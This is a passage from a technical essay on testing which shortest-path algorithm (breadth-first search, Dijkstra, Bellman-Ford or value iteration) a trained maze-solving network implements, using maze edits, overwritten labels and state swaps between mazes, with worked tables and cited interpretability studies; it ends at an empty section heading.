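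Dijkstra's algorithm can handle this too if it is given the right weights. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, define the reduced cost of a move as its total expected cost to the goal minus the expected cost from the cell it was meant to reach. For the risky move this is 3 in the first maze and 6 in the second. They prove that if no reduced cost is negative, one run of Dijkstra's algorithm with these weights finds the exact expected costs. In their simulated warehouse, where a robot sometimes slips sideways, no reduced cost was negative at slip probabilities up to 0.30.

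The reduced costs depend on the answer, so Arief and colleagues start with a guess and alternate between computing weights from the current estimates and running Dijkstra's algorithm on them. A network that passes the stricter test must account for what happens after a failure, but it could be doing so by running Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly. *Dijkstra Revisited* explains that value iteration extends more easily to uncertain moves because it does not have to track which labels can still change.

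Chance also affects when to read the answer. With the first door and no corridor, value iteration started from zero gives s the labels 1, 1.75, 2.31 and so on, which approach 4 but never reach it. If it starts from infinity, the label stays infinite, because every failed attempt leads back to an infinite label. With the corridor present and a start from zero, value iteration chooses the door in rounds 2 to 4 and switches to the corridor in round 5. A network stopped after three rounds could therefore be running value iteration correctly and still choose the door.

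### One-way doors, dead ends and cell numbers

Three other edits reveal something about how a network searches, though not which of the four algorithms it runs. One-way doors show whether it measures distances from the start or towards the goal:

```
    q
    ↓
s — m — t
    ↓
    p
```

A walker can enter p but not leave it, and can leave q but not enter it. A search from s gives p the label 2 and leaves q at infinity. A backward search from t gives q a finite label and leaves p at infinity. Both searches find the same route from s to t.

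The direction of a search does not identify the algorithm, although textbooks usually run value iteration from the goal and the other three from the start. LaValle's *Planning Algorithms* runs value iteration in both directions on a graph of five states. One state has no way out, and the forward version gives it a finite value (first 7, then 5) while the backward version leaves it at infinity throughout. The other three algorithms can also run in either direction. If they all use the same anchor and every passage has weight 1, one-way doors do not make their traces differ, because the proof of matching traces still works when a cell's neighbours are the cells with a passage into it.

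Dead ends show whether a program handles one cell at a time. In the corridor s–x–y–t, Dijkstra's algorithm settles t fourth. Add a dead end of two cells on the other side of s, and it must settle those as well before reaching t, which becomes the sixth:

```
q  p  s  x  y  t
```

A third dead-end cell would be as far from s as t is, so a tie-break would decide which of the two comes first. Cells beyond the third cause no further delay. For a program that handles cells one at a time, the delay is therefore the number of added cells that are closer to s than t is. A program that updates every cell at once labels t in round 3 with or without the dead end.

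This does not always distinguish Dijkstra's algorithm from Bellman-Ford. Vladimirsky calls Dijkstra's method inherently sequential, but describes a related method, Dial's, that sorts cells into buckets by label and can process a whole bucket in parallel. When every step has length 1, each bucket holds the cells at one distance from s. The investigator also has to time the right event, because a dead end of 100 cells next to s keeps Bellman-Ford running until round 101, although t's label is correct after round 3.

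Renumbering the cells without changing the maze exposes programs that overwrite labels in place. The order of the cells affects how many passes these programs need, as it did in the six-cell maze. Sedgewick and Wayne's code for Bellman-Ford goes through the cells in numerical order, so renumbering can speed it up or slow it down. A program that updates all cells at once takes the same number of rounds with any numbering. Order also matters for value iteration with in-place updates, which finishes in one pass if all costs are positive and the cells are in order of distance, according to *Monotone Causality in Opportunistically Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2023).

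Renumbering the cells can also change which of two equally short paths a program returns. A network that takes an image as input has no cell numbers, but mirroring the maze is a similar test. If the new path is not the mirror image of the old one, the network is probably biased toward certain directions.

### Edits that keep the maze unweighted

The easiest edits to a maze are lengthening a corridor, opening or closing a wall, adding a loop and moving the anchor. None of these makes the four algorithms disagree, because the proof that their traces match covers every unweighted, undirected graph, including the edited maze.

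For example, take the earlier ring of eight cells and wall off the one in the middle of the top row:

```
Before          After
0  1  2         0  #  6
1  #  3         1  #  5
2  3  4         2  3  4
```

After the edit, the top right corner is six steps away instead of two, and all four algorithms label it in round 6 instead of round 2. A network that responds correctly to the edit therefore supports all four equally, and more edits of this kind would not help tell them apart. Such edits can still rule out other procedures, like dead-end filling, which fails on loops.

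Drawing the cost of a passage as extra cells does not solve this problem. If we replace the passage of cost 5 in the first example with a corridor of five steps, the maze is unweighted again, and breadth-first search finds the same three-step route as the other algorithms.

We therefore need edge weights or random transitions in the input to separate the algorithms, and many maze networks cannot receive either. The network in *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* receives a grid marking the obstacles and the coordinates of the goal. The network in *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* (2018) receives a black and white image of the maze and another marking the start. The first paper takes its target distances from dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, and the second calls its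 ideal solution breadth-first search. Neither network could receive a maze on which value iteration and breadth-first search would give different distances.

An investigator could draw a passage with a higher weight, perhaps as a grey cell, but the network's response would be hard to interpret. Numeroso notes that an algorithm guarantees its results on every input that meets its preconditions, while neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training examples. Breadth-first search would ignore the weight, but a network that has never seen a grey cell may do something that none of the four algorithms would do, whichever one it runs on ordinary mazes.

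Much smaller changes can also make a network fail. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested two networks that earlier researchers had trained on colour pictures of mazes. In every training maze, the start cell had exactly one neighbour. Both networks solved all the test mazes of that kind at 9 by 9, the size used in training. When the start cell could have more neighbours, accuracy fell to 72% for one network and 94% for the other, even though the mazes were still unweighted and had no loops. A failure on a weighted maze would therefore be only weak evidence that a network isn't running Bellman-Ford or Dijkstra's algorithm.

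One could add a channel for weights and retrain the network, but it might then use a different procedure. Knutson and colleagues found that including even a tiny fraction of mazes with loops in training greatly improved accuracy on such mazes, and they suspected that the retrained networks had learned another algorithm. Training on weighted mazes could have the same effect, and the test would then show only how the new network works.

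### Two inputs that are always equal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that what we can learn about a system depends on how we can vary it. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no method can separate the two inside a language model from those texts alone.

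A small puzzle about causal models shows how this can lead to a wrong explanation. A system has two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3:

```
X1 → X3 → X5
X2 → X4
```

Only X1 affects the output. But suppose the two inputs are always equal, either (0, 0) or (1, 1). The candidate explanation is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. We align Y1 with X2, which is the wrong input, and align Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5.

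The candidate passes every test. On either input, its variables have the same values as their counterparts in the system. If we overwrite Y2 with 1 on the input (0, 0), the candidate's output becomes 1, and overwriting X3 has the same effect in the system. The puzzle challenges formal definitions of causal abstraction like that of Geiger and colleagues, because the candidate counts as a valid description under such tests even though it wrongly implies that X2 causes the output. The mistake appears only on an input such as (1, 0), where the candidate predicts 0 and the system returns 1.

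People look for mechanisms partly to predict what will happen on new inputs, and this candidate predicts wrongly on the first new one. This is a reason to reject it even though it predicts the correct output on every input that can occur. Any explanation could fail in this way, because for any finite set of inputs, one can construct a system that fits the explanation on all of them and departs from it on one more. But this candidate is wrong about which input produces the output even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its fault does not depend on any new input.

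A more practical suggestion is to attach a condition to the explanation, in this case "X1 equals X2". The condition makes the predictions reliable and shows people when not to use them. It does not correct the account of what causes the output, so it is not enough for someone who wants to know the mechanism.

On an unweighted graph, the number of steps in a path always equals its cost, just as X1 always equals X2. Suppose a network labels each cell with the number of the round in which activity first reached it, as breadth-first search does. An investigator who suspects Bellman-Ford and aligns its path costs with those labels will find that they match on every unweighted maze. The passage of cost 5 separates the two quantities, as the input (1, 0) does for X1 and X2, because its far end is one step away but at a cost of 5. When every passage costs 1, both descriptions predict the network's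 answers correctly, so those answers don't show whether it counts rounds or adds up costs.

The puzzle restricts the inputs but not what we may overwrite during a run. On the input (0, 0), setting X4 to 1 leaves the output at 0, which shows that the branch fed by X2 has no effect. In a maze network, we could change a cell's label partway through a run without changing the round number, so that the two differ even though every passage still has length 1.

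## Overwriting one value during the run

Overwriting one label partway through a run can distinguish the four algorithms even on an unweighted maze, where their labels otherwise always match. The algorithms later reuse different stored values, so the same error affects them differently.

Take a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with the anchor at cell 0. Stop each algorithm after round 3, when the labels are 0, 1, 2, 3, ∞, ∞. For Dijkstra's algorithm, this is the moment just before it takes cell 3 from the queue. The algorithms hold the same labels but different additional information:

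| Algorithm | Stored besides the labels |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | visited cells 0–3, frontier cell 3, round number 3 |
| Dijkstra | settled cells 0–2, queue of cells 3–5 |
| Bellman-Ford | nothing |
| Value iteration | nothing |

Each intervention below changes one label and leaves everything else alone.

### Erasing a correct label

If we replace cell 1's label with infinity, breadth-first search never restores it. In round 4 the search labels cell 4, the only unvisited neighbour of the frontier, and in round 5 it labels cell 5. The final labels are 0, ∞, 2, 3, 4, 5. Dijkstra's algorithm ends with the same labels, because it only changes the labels of cells still in the queue and cell 1 has left it. Also removing cell 1 from the visited or settled set would not restore its label, because its neighbours, cells 0 and 2, have already had their turn to pass on a label.

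Bellman-Ford and value iteration update every cell in every round, so both restore cell 1 at once. In this table, finite labels that are wrong are in bold:

| Round | Bellman-Ford | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 3, after the erasure | 0, ∞, 2, 3, ∞, ∞ | 0, ∞, 2, 3, ∞, ∞ |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, ∞ | 0, 1, **4**, 3, 4, ∞ |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, **5**, 4, 5 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, **6**, 5 |
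| 7 | | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **7** |
| 8 | | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

In round 4, cell 2 can no longer get its label from the neighbour that supplied it, and the lowest label available from its neighbours is 4, through cell 3. Bellman-Ford keeps cell 2's old label of 2, so the labels after round 4 are exactly those of an undisturbed run. Value iteration doesn't use the old label, so it gives cell 2 a label of 4, which is the length of a walk from the anchor to cell 3 and back to cell 2. One round later, cell 2's label is correct again, but cell 3's becomes 5 because both its neighbours were labeled 4 after round 4. The wrong label is always 2 too high, and the error moves outward one cell per round until it passes the end of the corridor.

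Such an error disappears within D rounds, where D is the number of steps from the anchor to the farthest cell, provided the anchor keeps its 0 and no overwritten label is negative. After m more rounds of value iteration, a cell's label is the smaller of two numbers. The first is the length of the shortest route of at most m steps from the anchor. The second is m plus the label that some cell m steps back along a walk had just after the intervention, so it is at least m. Once m reaches D, the first number is the true distance and the second is at least as large, so the label is correct. In the corridor D is 5, so any error introduced after round 3 is gone by round 8.

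A network has to run long enough for this to be visible. An undisturbed run has all its labels by round 5, but if a network running value iteration were stopped at that round after the erasure, it would still have a 5 at cell 3.

### Planting a false label

Now start again from round 3 and write 0 into cell 2. Breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm both end with 0, 1, 0, 3, 4, 5. They keep the false label because neither will update cell 2 again, and they don't spread it because neither will use it to label another cell. The other two algorithms do spread it:

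| Round | Bellman-Ford | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 3, after the change | 0, 1, **0**, 3, ∞, ∞ | 0, 1, **0**, 3, ∞, ∞ |
| 4 | 0, 1, **0**, **1**, 4, ∞ | 0, 1, 2, **1**, 4, ∞ |
| 5 | 0, 1, **0**, **1**, **2**, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, **2**, 5 |
| 6 | 0, 1, **0**, **1**, **2**, **3** | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **3** |
| 7 | 0, 1, **0**, **1**, **2**, **3** | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Bellman-Ford cannot undo this kind of error because its labels never rise. Cell 2 keeps its 0 and acts as a second anchor for the cells beyond it. Value iteration discards the 0 after one round, but cell 3 has already used it by then, so the error still travels to the end of the corridor. As before, each cell's value is corrected after the error passes. The error is gone one round sooner than in the erasure example because it started one cell further out.

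Neither intervention separates breadth-first search from Dijkstra's algorithm. For that, the false label has to go into a cell that both are about to expand. Writing 0 into cell 3 separates all four:

| Change after round 3 | Breadth-first search | Dijkstra | Bellman-Ford | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase cell 1 | 0, ∞, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, ∞, 2, 3, 4, 5 | correct from round 5 | correct from round 8 |
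| Write 0 into cell 2 | 0, 1, 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | correct from round 7 |
| Write 0 into cell 3 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 | correct from round 8 |

In the last row, breadth-first search gives cell 4 the right label because it uses the round number and never reads cell 3's label. Dijkstra's algorithm adds 1 to cell 3's label, so cell 4 gets 1 and cell 5 gets 2, but it doesn't change cell 2's label because cell 2 is settled. Bellman-Ford has no settled cells, so it lowers cell 2's label as well.

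These patterns differ in how much they reveal about a network. Persistence is weak evidence, since a network broken by the intervention would also fail to recover. Repair is better evidence, but a network that stores a label in two places could also restore it from the copy the investigator didn't overwrite. An error that travels outward and vanishes is much more specific to value iteration, where the investigator can predict the wrong label's location and value in each round.

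### Bellman-Ford with and without the old label

The contrast between Bellman-Ford and value iteration depends on the convention that a cell running Bellman-Ford compares the distances through its neighbours with its own old label. Many descriptions of Bellman-Ford, including one by Bellman, leave out the old label.

Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem*, gives both original methods. Lester Ford's method, from 1956, looks for a passage that would lower a label and lowers it, so no label ever rises. Richard Bellman's, from 1958, fixes the destination's label at 0 and recomputes every other label as

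```
new[i] = min over j other than i of  t(i,j) + old[j]
```

where `t(i,j)` is the travel time from i to j. The condition "other than i" excludes the cell's own label. On the corridor, with missing passages given infinite travel time, this formula produces the value iteration columns of the tables above. Bellman started from the lengths of the direct roads to the destination and observed that the labels then never increase, so there was no reason to include the old label.

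The difference matters in a network whose connections change. In *The Bellman-Ford Algorithm and “Distributed Bellman-Ford”*, Walden describes the routing program of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which he helped to develop in 1969. About every 0.6 seconds, each node set its distance to itself to 0 and recomputed its other distances using only its neighbours' latest reports. If a link failed, the distances that depended on it could rise, whereas under Ford's rule they would have stayed too low. Walden considers this automatic adjustment a strength of the method, as long as the network does not change faster than routing information spreads. Despite the difference from Ford's rule, a widely used 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and Robert Gallager called a very similar method "distributed, asynchronous Bellman-Ford".

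Work on neural networks has the same ambiguity. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first defines the Bellman-Ford update as a minimum over a node's neighbours. It then counts each node as its own neighbour, joined by a self-loop of weight 0, so the minimum includes the node's old label. The update rules with and without the old label therefore differ only by these self-loops, and the same program runs one or the other depending on whether the graph contains them.

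A network can also learn the comparison without self-loops. He and colleagues trained one version of their shortest-path network without them and examined the weights. The network had learned to combine the best neighbour's offer x with the cell's own label y by computing

```
min(x, y) = x - max(0, x - y)
```

If x is smaller than y, the subtracted term is 0 and the result is x. Otherwise the term is x − y and the result is y. The part of the network that did the computation had 17 of the 18,240 connections, compared with 10 in the version with self-loops.

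In an ordinary run, only the anchor needs this comparison, to keep its label at 0. But all cells in a graph network share the same weights, so a rule learned for the anchor applies to every cell. This is some reason to expect a cell's old label to affect its new one in networks that receive the anchor only as a starting label. A network whose input identifies the anchor in every round could instead learn to hold the anchor's label at 0, as value iteration does.

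The two rules could be considered different algorithms or two implementations of one. Walden, writing as a programmer, says that the order of processing and the way comparisons are made "are the essence of what makes an algorithm". Otherwise, Walden argues, Bellman's method and perhaps even Dijkstra's would be special cases of Ford's, which does not specify the order in which to examine the passages. But Blass and colleagues point out that most mathematicians would give the name "Euclidean algorithm" both to Euclid's own version, which repeatedly subtracts, and to the version people usually give when asked, which repeatedly divides. They argue that whether two methods are the same algorithm depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. The two rules are different algorithms for the purpose of predicting what happens after a disturbance.

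Breadth-first search has the same problem. In Moore's original 1959 version, each round gives the label k + 1 to every unlabeled cell next to a cell labeled k. This version stores no separate frontier, so writing 0 into cell 3 leaves no cell labeled 3, and the search stops with cells 4 and 5 still at infinity. The version with a stored frontier labels both correctly. The claim that a network "runs Bellman-Ford" or "runs breadth-first search" is therefore too vague to test by overwriting labels unless it specifies what the network stores and how those values are updated.

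### States that no maze produces

The main objection to these tests is that the overwritten states never occur on a real input. In an unweighted maze, only the anchor ever has the label 0, and its neighbours have the label 1 from the first round on. An algorithm's rule still determines what happens after an overwrite breaks this pattern, but a trained network was never trained on such states, so its response may come from parts of the network that play no role in solving mazes.

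Only labels that never occur in an ordinary run can distinguish Bellman-Ford from value iteration on an unweighted maze, so a gentler intervention would not avoid the problem.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examine this objection for neural networks in general. They call a state divergent if it lies outside the range of states that the network reaches on its own, and they distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless if the later computation ignores the unusual part of the state. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing the number from 2 to 7 does not affect them, even if 7 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the state.

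Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that answers A if their total activity is positive and B otherwise. There are two natural states of each class. The investigator tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the A states and the B states, a common kind of intervention:

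| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both shifted states give the answer the investigator hoped for, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. Someone who saw only the answers would mistake the first result for evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

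An intervention can also have effects that the test does not reveal. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and an input that represents context. No natural state gives C when the context value is below 1. The shifted state still gives A when the value is low, but it gives C once the value passes 0.75. Finding every such effect would require testing every context.

Divergence itself is common. Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One adds an average difference, as in the example. Another replaces the activity with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activity from a few active features. The third copies rotated coordinates from another run, as in the earlier "p and q" example. All three produced states that were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. Grant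 and colleagues note that this does not make the conclusions drawn with these methods wrong, since the divergence could be harmless.

They also prove that divergence can occur even when the new values are copied from real runs. Replacing some coordinates of one natural state with those of another can produce a state that is not natural, unless the natural states include every combination of the values that each coordinate takes. Maze labels are far from meeting that condition. For example, infinity is a natural label for cell 1 at the start, and 2 is a natural label for cell 2 later on, but the two never occur together.

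As a remedy, they propose adding a penalty when learning which part of the activity to overwrite. For each intervention, the investigator collects natural states in which the variables have the intended values, averages them, and penalises the distance between this average and the overwritten state. On one of the language models, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a simulated task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training.

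Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces all divergence, not just the pernicious kind, and that even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway. The penalty is also hard to apply to a planted error, because no natural state has a 0 at both the anchor and cell 2, which leaves nothing to average. An investigator could make the activity at cell 2 resemble that of real anchors in other mazes, but the cell would then be natural only on its own, not in combination with its neighbours.

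Later experiments suggest that distance from natural states is the wrong thing to measure. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models, so they knew which interventions succeeded because of those pathways. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a hidden pathway, because those successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

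Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later units in the network. They held each one within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their usual range. This is reassuring about standard interventions, although the test would have missed nearly all pathways that involve only unusual combinations of unit values. It is less reassuring about planted errors, because standard interventions are meant to produce a state that the network could have reached on another input, while a second 0 in a maze is meant to be a state that it could not reach.

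A network that reads the maze afresh in every round allows a test that does not overwrite any activity. Let the network finish the ring of eight cells from the earlier example, then wall off the middle of the top row and let it continue from the labels it already has:

```
Labels left over     Correct labels
0  #  2              0  #  6
1  #  3              1  #  5
2  3  4              2  3  4
```

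Bellman-Ford leaves the old labels as they are because it can't raise any of them. Value iteration raises the top right corner's label from 2 to 4, keeps it there for a round and then raises it to 6. It also raises the label of the cell below from 3 to 5. Breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm have already finished and change nothing, so this test separates value iteration from the other three. The maze and the leftover labels are each natural, but their combination is not, so this test weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

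## Swapping states between two mazes

Copying values from a donor maze into a base maze avoids inventing labels, because every value comes from a real run. The combination of values may still be one that no maze produces. Even when swaps are limited to values from real runs, two are enough to make each of the four algorithms produce a different pattern of answers.

### Swapping the whole state

The plain corridor is the same row of six cells as before, with the anchor at cell 0. The shortcut corridor also has a passage between cells 0 and 4.

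```
Plain:      0 — 1 — 2 — 3 — 4 — 5

Shortcut:   0 — 1 — 2 — 3 — 4 — 5
            └───────────────┘
```

Cell 5 is five steps from the anchor in the plain corridor and two steps in the shortcut corridor. After round 2, the algorithms hold the following:

| | Plain corridor | Shortcut corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of cells 0 to 5 | 0, 1, 2, ∞, ∞, ∞ | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Breadth-first search: visited | 0, 1, 2 | all |
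| Breadth-first search: frontier | 2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Dijkstra: settled | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 4 |
| Dijkstra: queue | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |

The swap copies everything an algorithm stores, including the round number, which is 2 in both runs. The walls stay as they are in the base maze. We then let the run finish and read the label of cell 5.

Moving the states from the shortcut corridor into the plain one makes the labels of cells 3, 4 and 5 too low, because the plain corridor has no passage from cell 0 to cell 4. Breadth-first search has visited every cell, so it stops and leaves cell 5 at 2. Dijkstra's algorithm still has cells 2, 3 and 5 in its queue, all with the label 2. Each can only give its neighbours a label of 3, which is higher than the labels they already have, so nothing changes. Bellman-Ford changes nothing either. Cell 4 keeps its label of 1, which is consistent with the 2s on both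 sides of it. All three algorithms answer 2.

Value iteration discards cell 4's label in the next round and gradually recovers. Wrong labels are in bold:

| Round | Value iteration: cells 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 2, after the swap | 0, 1, 2, **2**, **1**, **2** |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, **2**, **3**, **2** |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, **3**, **4** |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **4** |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

It answers 5, the correct distance in the plain corridor. This takes until round 6, one round longer than an undisturbed run.

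This swap copies the state from a run on the plain corridor into a run on the corridor with the shortcut, where the passage from cell 0 to cell 4 is open. Breadth-first search has only cell 2 in its frontier. It expanded cell 0 in round 1 of the plain run and never returns to it, so it doesn't use the passage. It labels cells 3, 4 and 5 in rounds 3, 4 and 5, and answers 5. Dijkstra's algorithm has already settled cell 0 and moves down the corridor one cell at a time, so it also answers 5.

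Bellman-Ford and value iteration recompute cell 4's label from all its neighbours, including cell 0. In both, the labels are 0, 1, 2, 3, 1, ∞ after round 3 and 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 after round 4, so both return 2.

If we had copied only the labels, breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm would have left cell 5's label at infinity. Only cell 4 can label cell 5, and in the shortcut corridor cell 4 has already been processed by the end of round 2. An answer of 5 is therefore also evidence that the swap moved the frontier or the queue.

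### Swapping one label

Breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm are still tied. As with planted labels, a single changed label in a cell that both are about to expand can separate them. In this maze the anchor is s:

```
        a
      /   \
s — r       t
      \   /
        b
```

After round 2, r has the label 1, a and b have the label 2, and t is still at infinity. The donor has an additional passage from s to a, so a's label there is 1. We copy that label into the base, which changes a's label from 2 to 1, and read t at the end:

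- Breadth-first search expands a and b in round 3 and gives t the round number, 3. It never reads a's label.
- Dijkstra's algorithm takes a first because it has the smallest label, and gives t the label 2. When it takes b, the offer of 3 is no improvement.
- Bellman-Ford gives t the label 2 and keeps it, because a keeps its label of 1.
- Value iteration also gives t the label 2 in round 3. But in the same round it recomputes a's label from r and gets 2, so in round 4 t's label rises to 3.

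The answer for breadth-first search assumes that labels come from the round number. Many textbook versions instead add 1 to the label of the cell they are expanding. Such a version gives t the label 3 if it expands b first. If it expands a first, it gives t the label 2 and behaves exactly like Dijkstra's algorithm here.

The answers to all three swaps are:

| Swap | Base without a swap | Breadth-first search | Dijkstra | Bellman-Ford | Value iteration |
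|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut state into plain corridor | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Plain state into shortcut corridor | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| One label, at a | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last two rows separate all four algorithms. Breadth-first search returns 5 and 3, Dijkstra's algorithm 5 and 2, Bellman-Ford 2 and 2, and value iteration 2 and 3. No other pair of rows separates all four. The results in the first two rows are the same for breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, and those in the first and last rows are the same for Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford.

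In the last column, overwriting activity that has no influence on the output would also pass the test for value iteration, because a long enough run of value iteration always ends with the answer that the base gives without a swap. Geiger and colleagues call a pair of inputs "impactful" if the swap changes the candidate's output. By that standard, value iteration has no impactful pairs at the end of such a run.

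Reading the labels during the run solves this problem. After the one-label swap, value iteration gives t the label 2 in round 3 and 3 in round 4, whereas a network unaffected by the swap would give it 3 in both. When the shortcut state goes into the plain corridor, cell 5 has the labels 2, 4, 4 and 5 in rounds 3 to 6. Without the swap, they would be ∞, ∞, 5 and 5.

### Choosing the base and the donor

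These examples suggest choosing pairs of mazes in which the donor's state is false in the base. If we pause both runs after the same round, this means that at least one copied label differs from the label the base already had.

Which algorithms a swap can separate depends on whether the false labels are too low or too high. A donor maze with an extra passage supplies labels that are too low, which can separate value iteration from Bellman-Ford. A donor that lacks a passage supplies infinities where the base maze should have distances, which can separate those two algorithms from breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. In both cases, the false labels must affect the cell we read.

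Suppose instead that the donor is the plain corridor with an extra passage between cells 3 and 5. After round 2, no search has gone far enough for this passage to matter, so the labels are 0, 1, 2, ∞, ∞, ∞ in both mazes. Copying them changes nothing, and all four algorithms answer 5. Even a thousand such swaps would not distinguish the candidates, because all of them would get a perfect score.

Copying a later state of the same maze into an earlier round has a similar weakness. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports that the same kind of intervention slightly improved the accuracy of a network that solves Sudoku puzzles in repeated steps. This is good evidence that the later state is closer to a solution. In a maze, however, all four algorithms would benefit from a head start, so an improvement would not help us choose among them.

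Under the rule, the candidates must disagree after the swap, so an impactful pair is not always enough. Because the candidates agree on the base's ordinary answer, a swap can separate two of them only if it changes the answer of at least one. But putting the shortcut state into the plain corridor changes the answers of three algorithms and leaves them tied. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) applies the criterion of disagreement more generally. It looks for the smallest intervention on which two models give different outputs, whereas research on counterfactual explanations usually looks for the smallest change that flips the output of one model. Adding or removing a single passage is a small intervention in this sense, and it keeps the predictions simple enough to work out by hand.

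Careful pairing seems to matter much less when the aim is only to find where a network stores a variable. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports that shuffling which donor went with which base lowered accuracy from 89.94% to 89.87% with one training target and from 91.40% to 90.06% with another. I would not extend this result to choosing between algorithms, because shuffled pairs cannot help if the candidates give the same answer on them.

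### When the state includes the walls

In the swaps so far, the walls have come from the base maze. But a network might read the maze once, store the walls in its hidden state and work from that copy. Swapping the whole state would then replace the walls too, and the network would finish the donor's run. Every algorithm would return 2 when the shortcut state goes into the plain corridor, and 5 when the plain state goes into the shortcut corridor.

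The one-label swap can fail in the same way. If the activity we copy for cell a also records its passages, a will still have a passage to s after the swap. Value iteration then recomputes a's label as 1 in every round, and t stays at 2. The two swaps that separated all four algorithms now give:

| Swap, with stored walls | Breadth-first search | Dijkstra | Bellman-Ford | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
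| Plain state into shortcut corridor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One label, at a | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bellman-Ford and value iteration now show exactly the pattern we expected from Dijkstra's algorithm. This is worse than an inconclusive test, because we would identify the wrong algorithm with some confidence.

A network that rereads the maze at every step may still store where the walls are. Rodrigues and Kang studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million weights, one slowly changing hidden state and one fast one. It receives the puzzle again at every update of the fast state, but probes could still read the walls and open cells of a maze from its earliest hidden states. Removing the directions the probes relied on had about as much effect as removing random directions, so the probes alone don't show that the network uses this information.

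Rodrigues and Kang's swaps between Sudoku puzzles are stronger evidence. When they inserted the slow state from a donor puzzle, the output shifted towards the donor's constraints and partly overwrote digits given in the base puzzle. The network was still receiving the base puzzle, so the copied state must have contained some information about the donor puzzle.

The maze results are harder to interpret. Replacing the fast state from one maze (the base) with that from another (the donor) at the fourth step or later reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. The network might have been drawing the donor's route, which would often run through the base's walls, or it might have been producing nonsense. Comparing the output with the donor's route would help tell which. The routes had also mostly settled after the first update, so these swaps probably came too late to show how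 the network searches.

We can test whether the swap moves stored walls by using the donor with an extra passage between cells 3 and 5. After round 2, its labels, frontier and queue all match those of the plain corridor. This pair therefore can't distinguish the algorithms, and only stored walls can make the swap change the answer. The network answers 5 if it uses the base's walls, and 4 if it uses walls stored from the donor, where cell 5 is four steps away.

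Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran a control of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their network moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, and the network sometimes goes there even when the cheese is elsewhere. Partway through the network, 11 of 128 channels appeared to track the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from other mazes, and looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate.

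The swap changed the network's preferred move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze. In the control, where the cheese was in the same place, the swap still changed the move in 11% of cases. If the channels affected behaviour only through the location of the cheese, the control figure should have been zero. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak influence through something else.

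### Copying too much or too little

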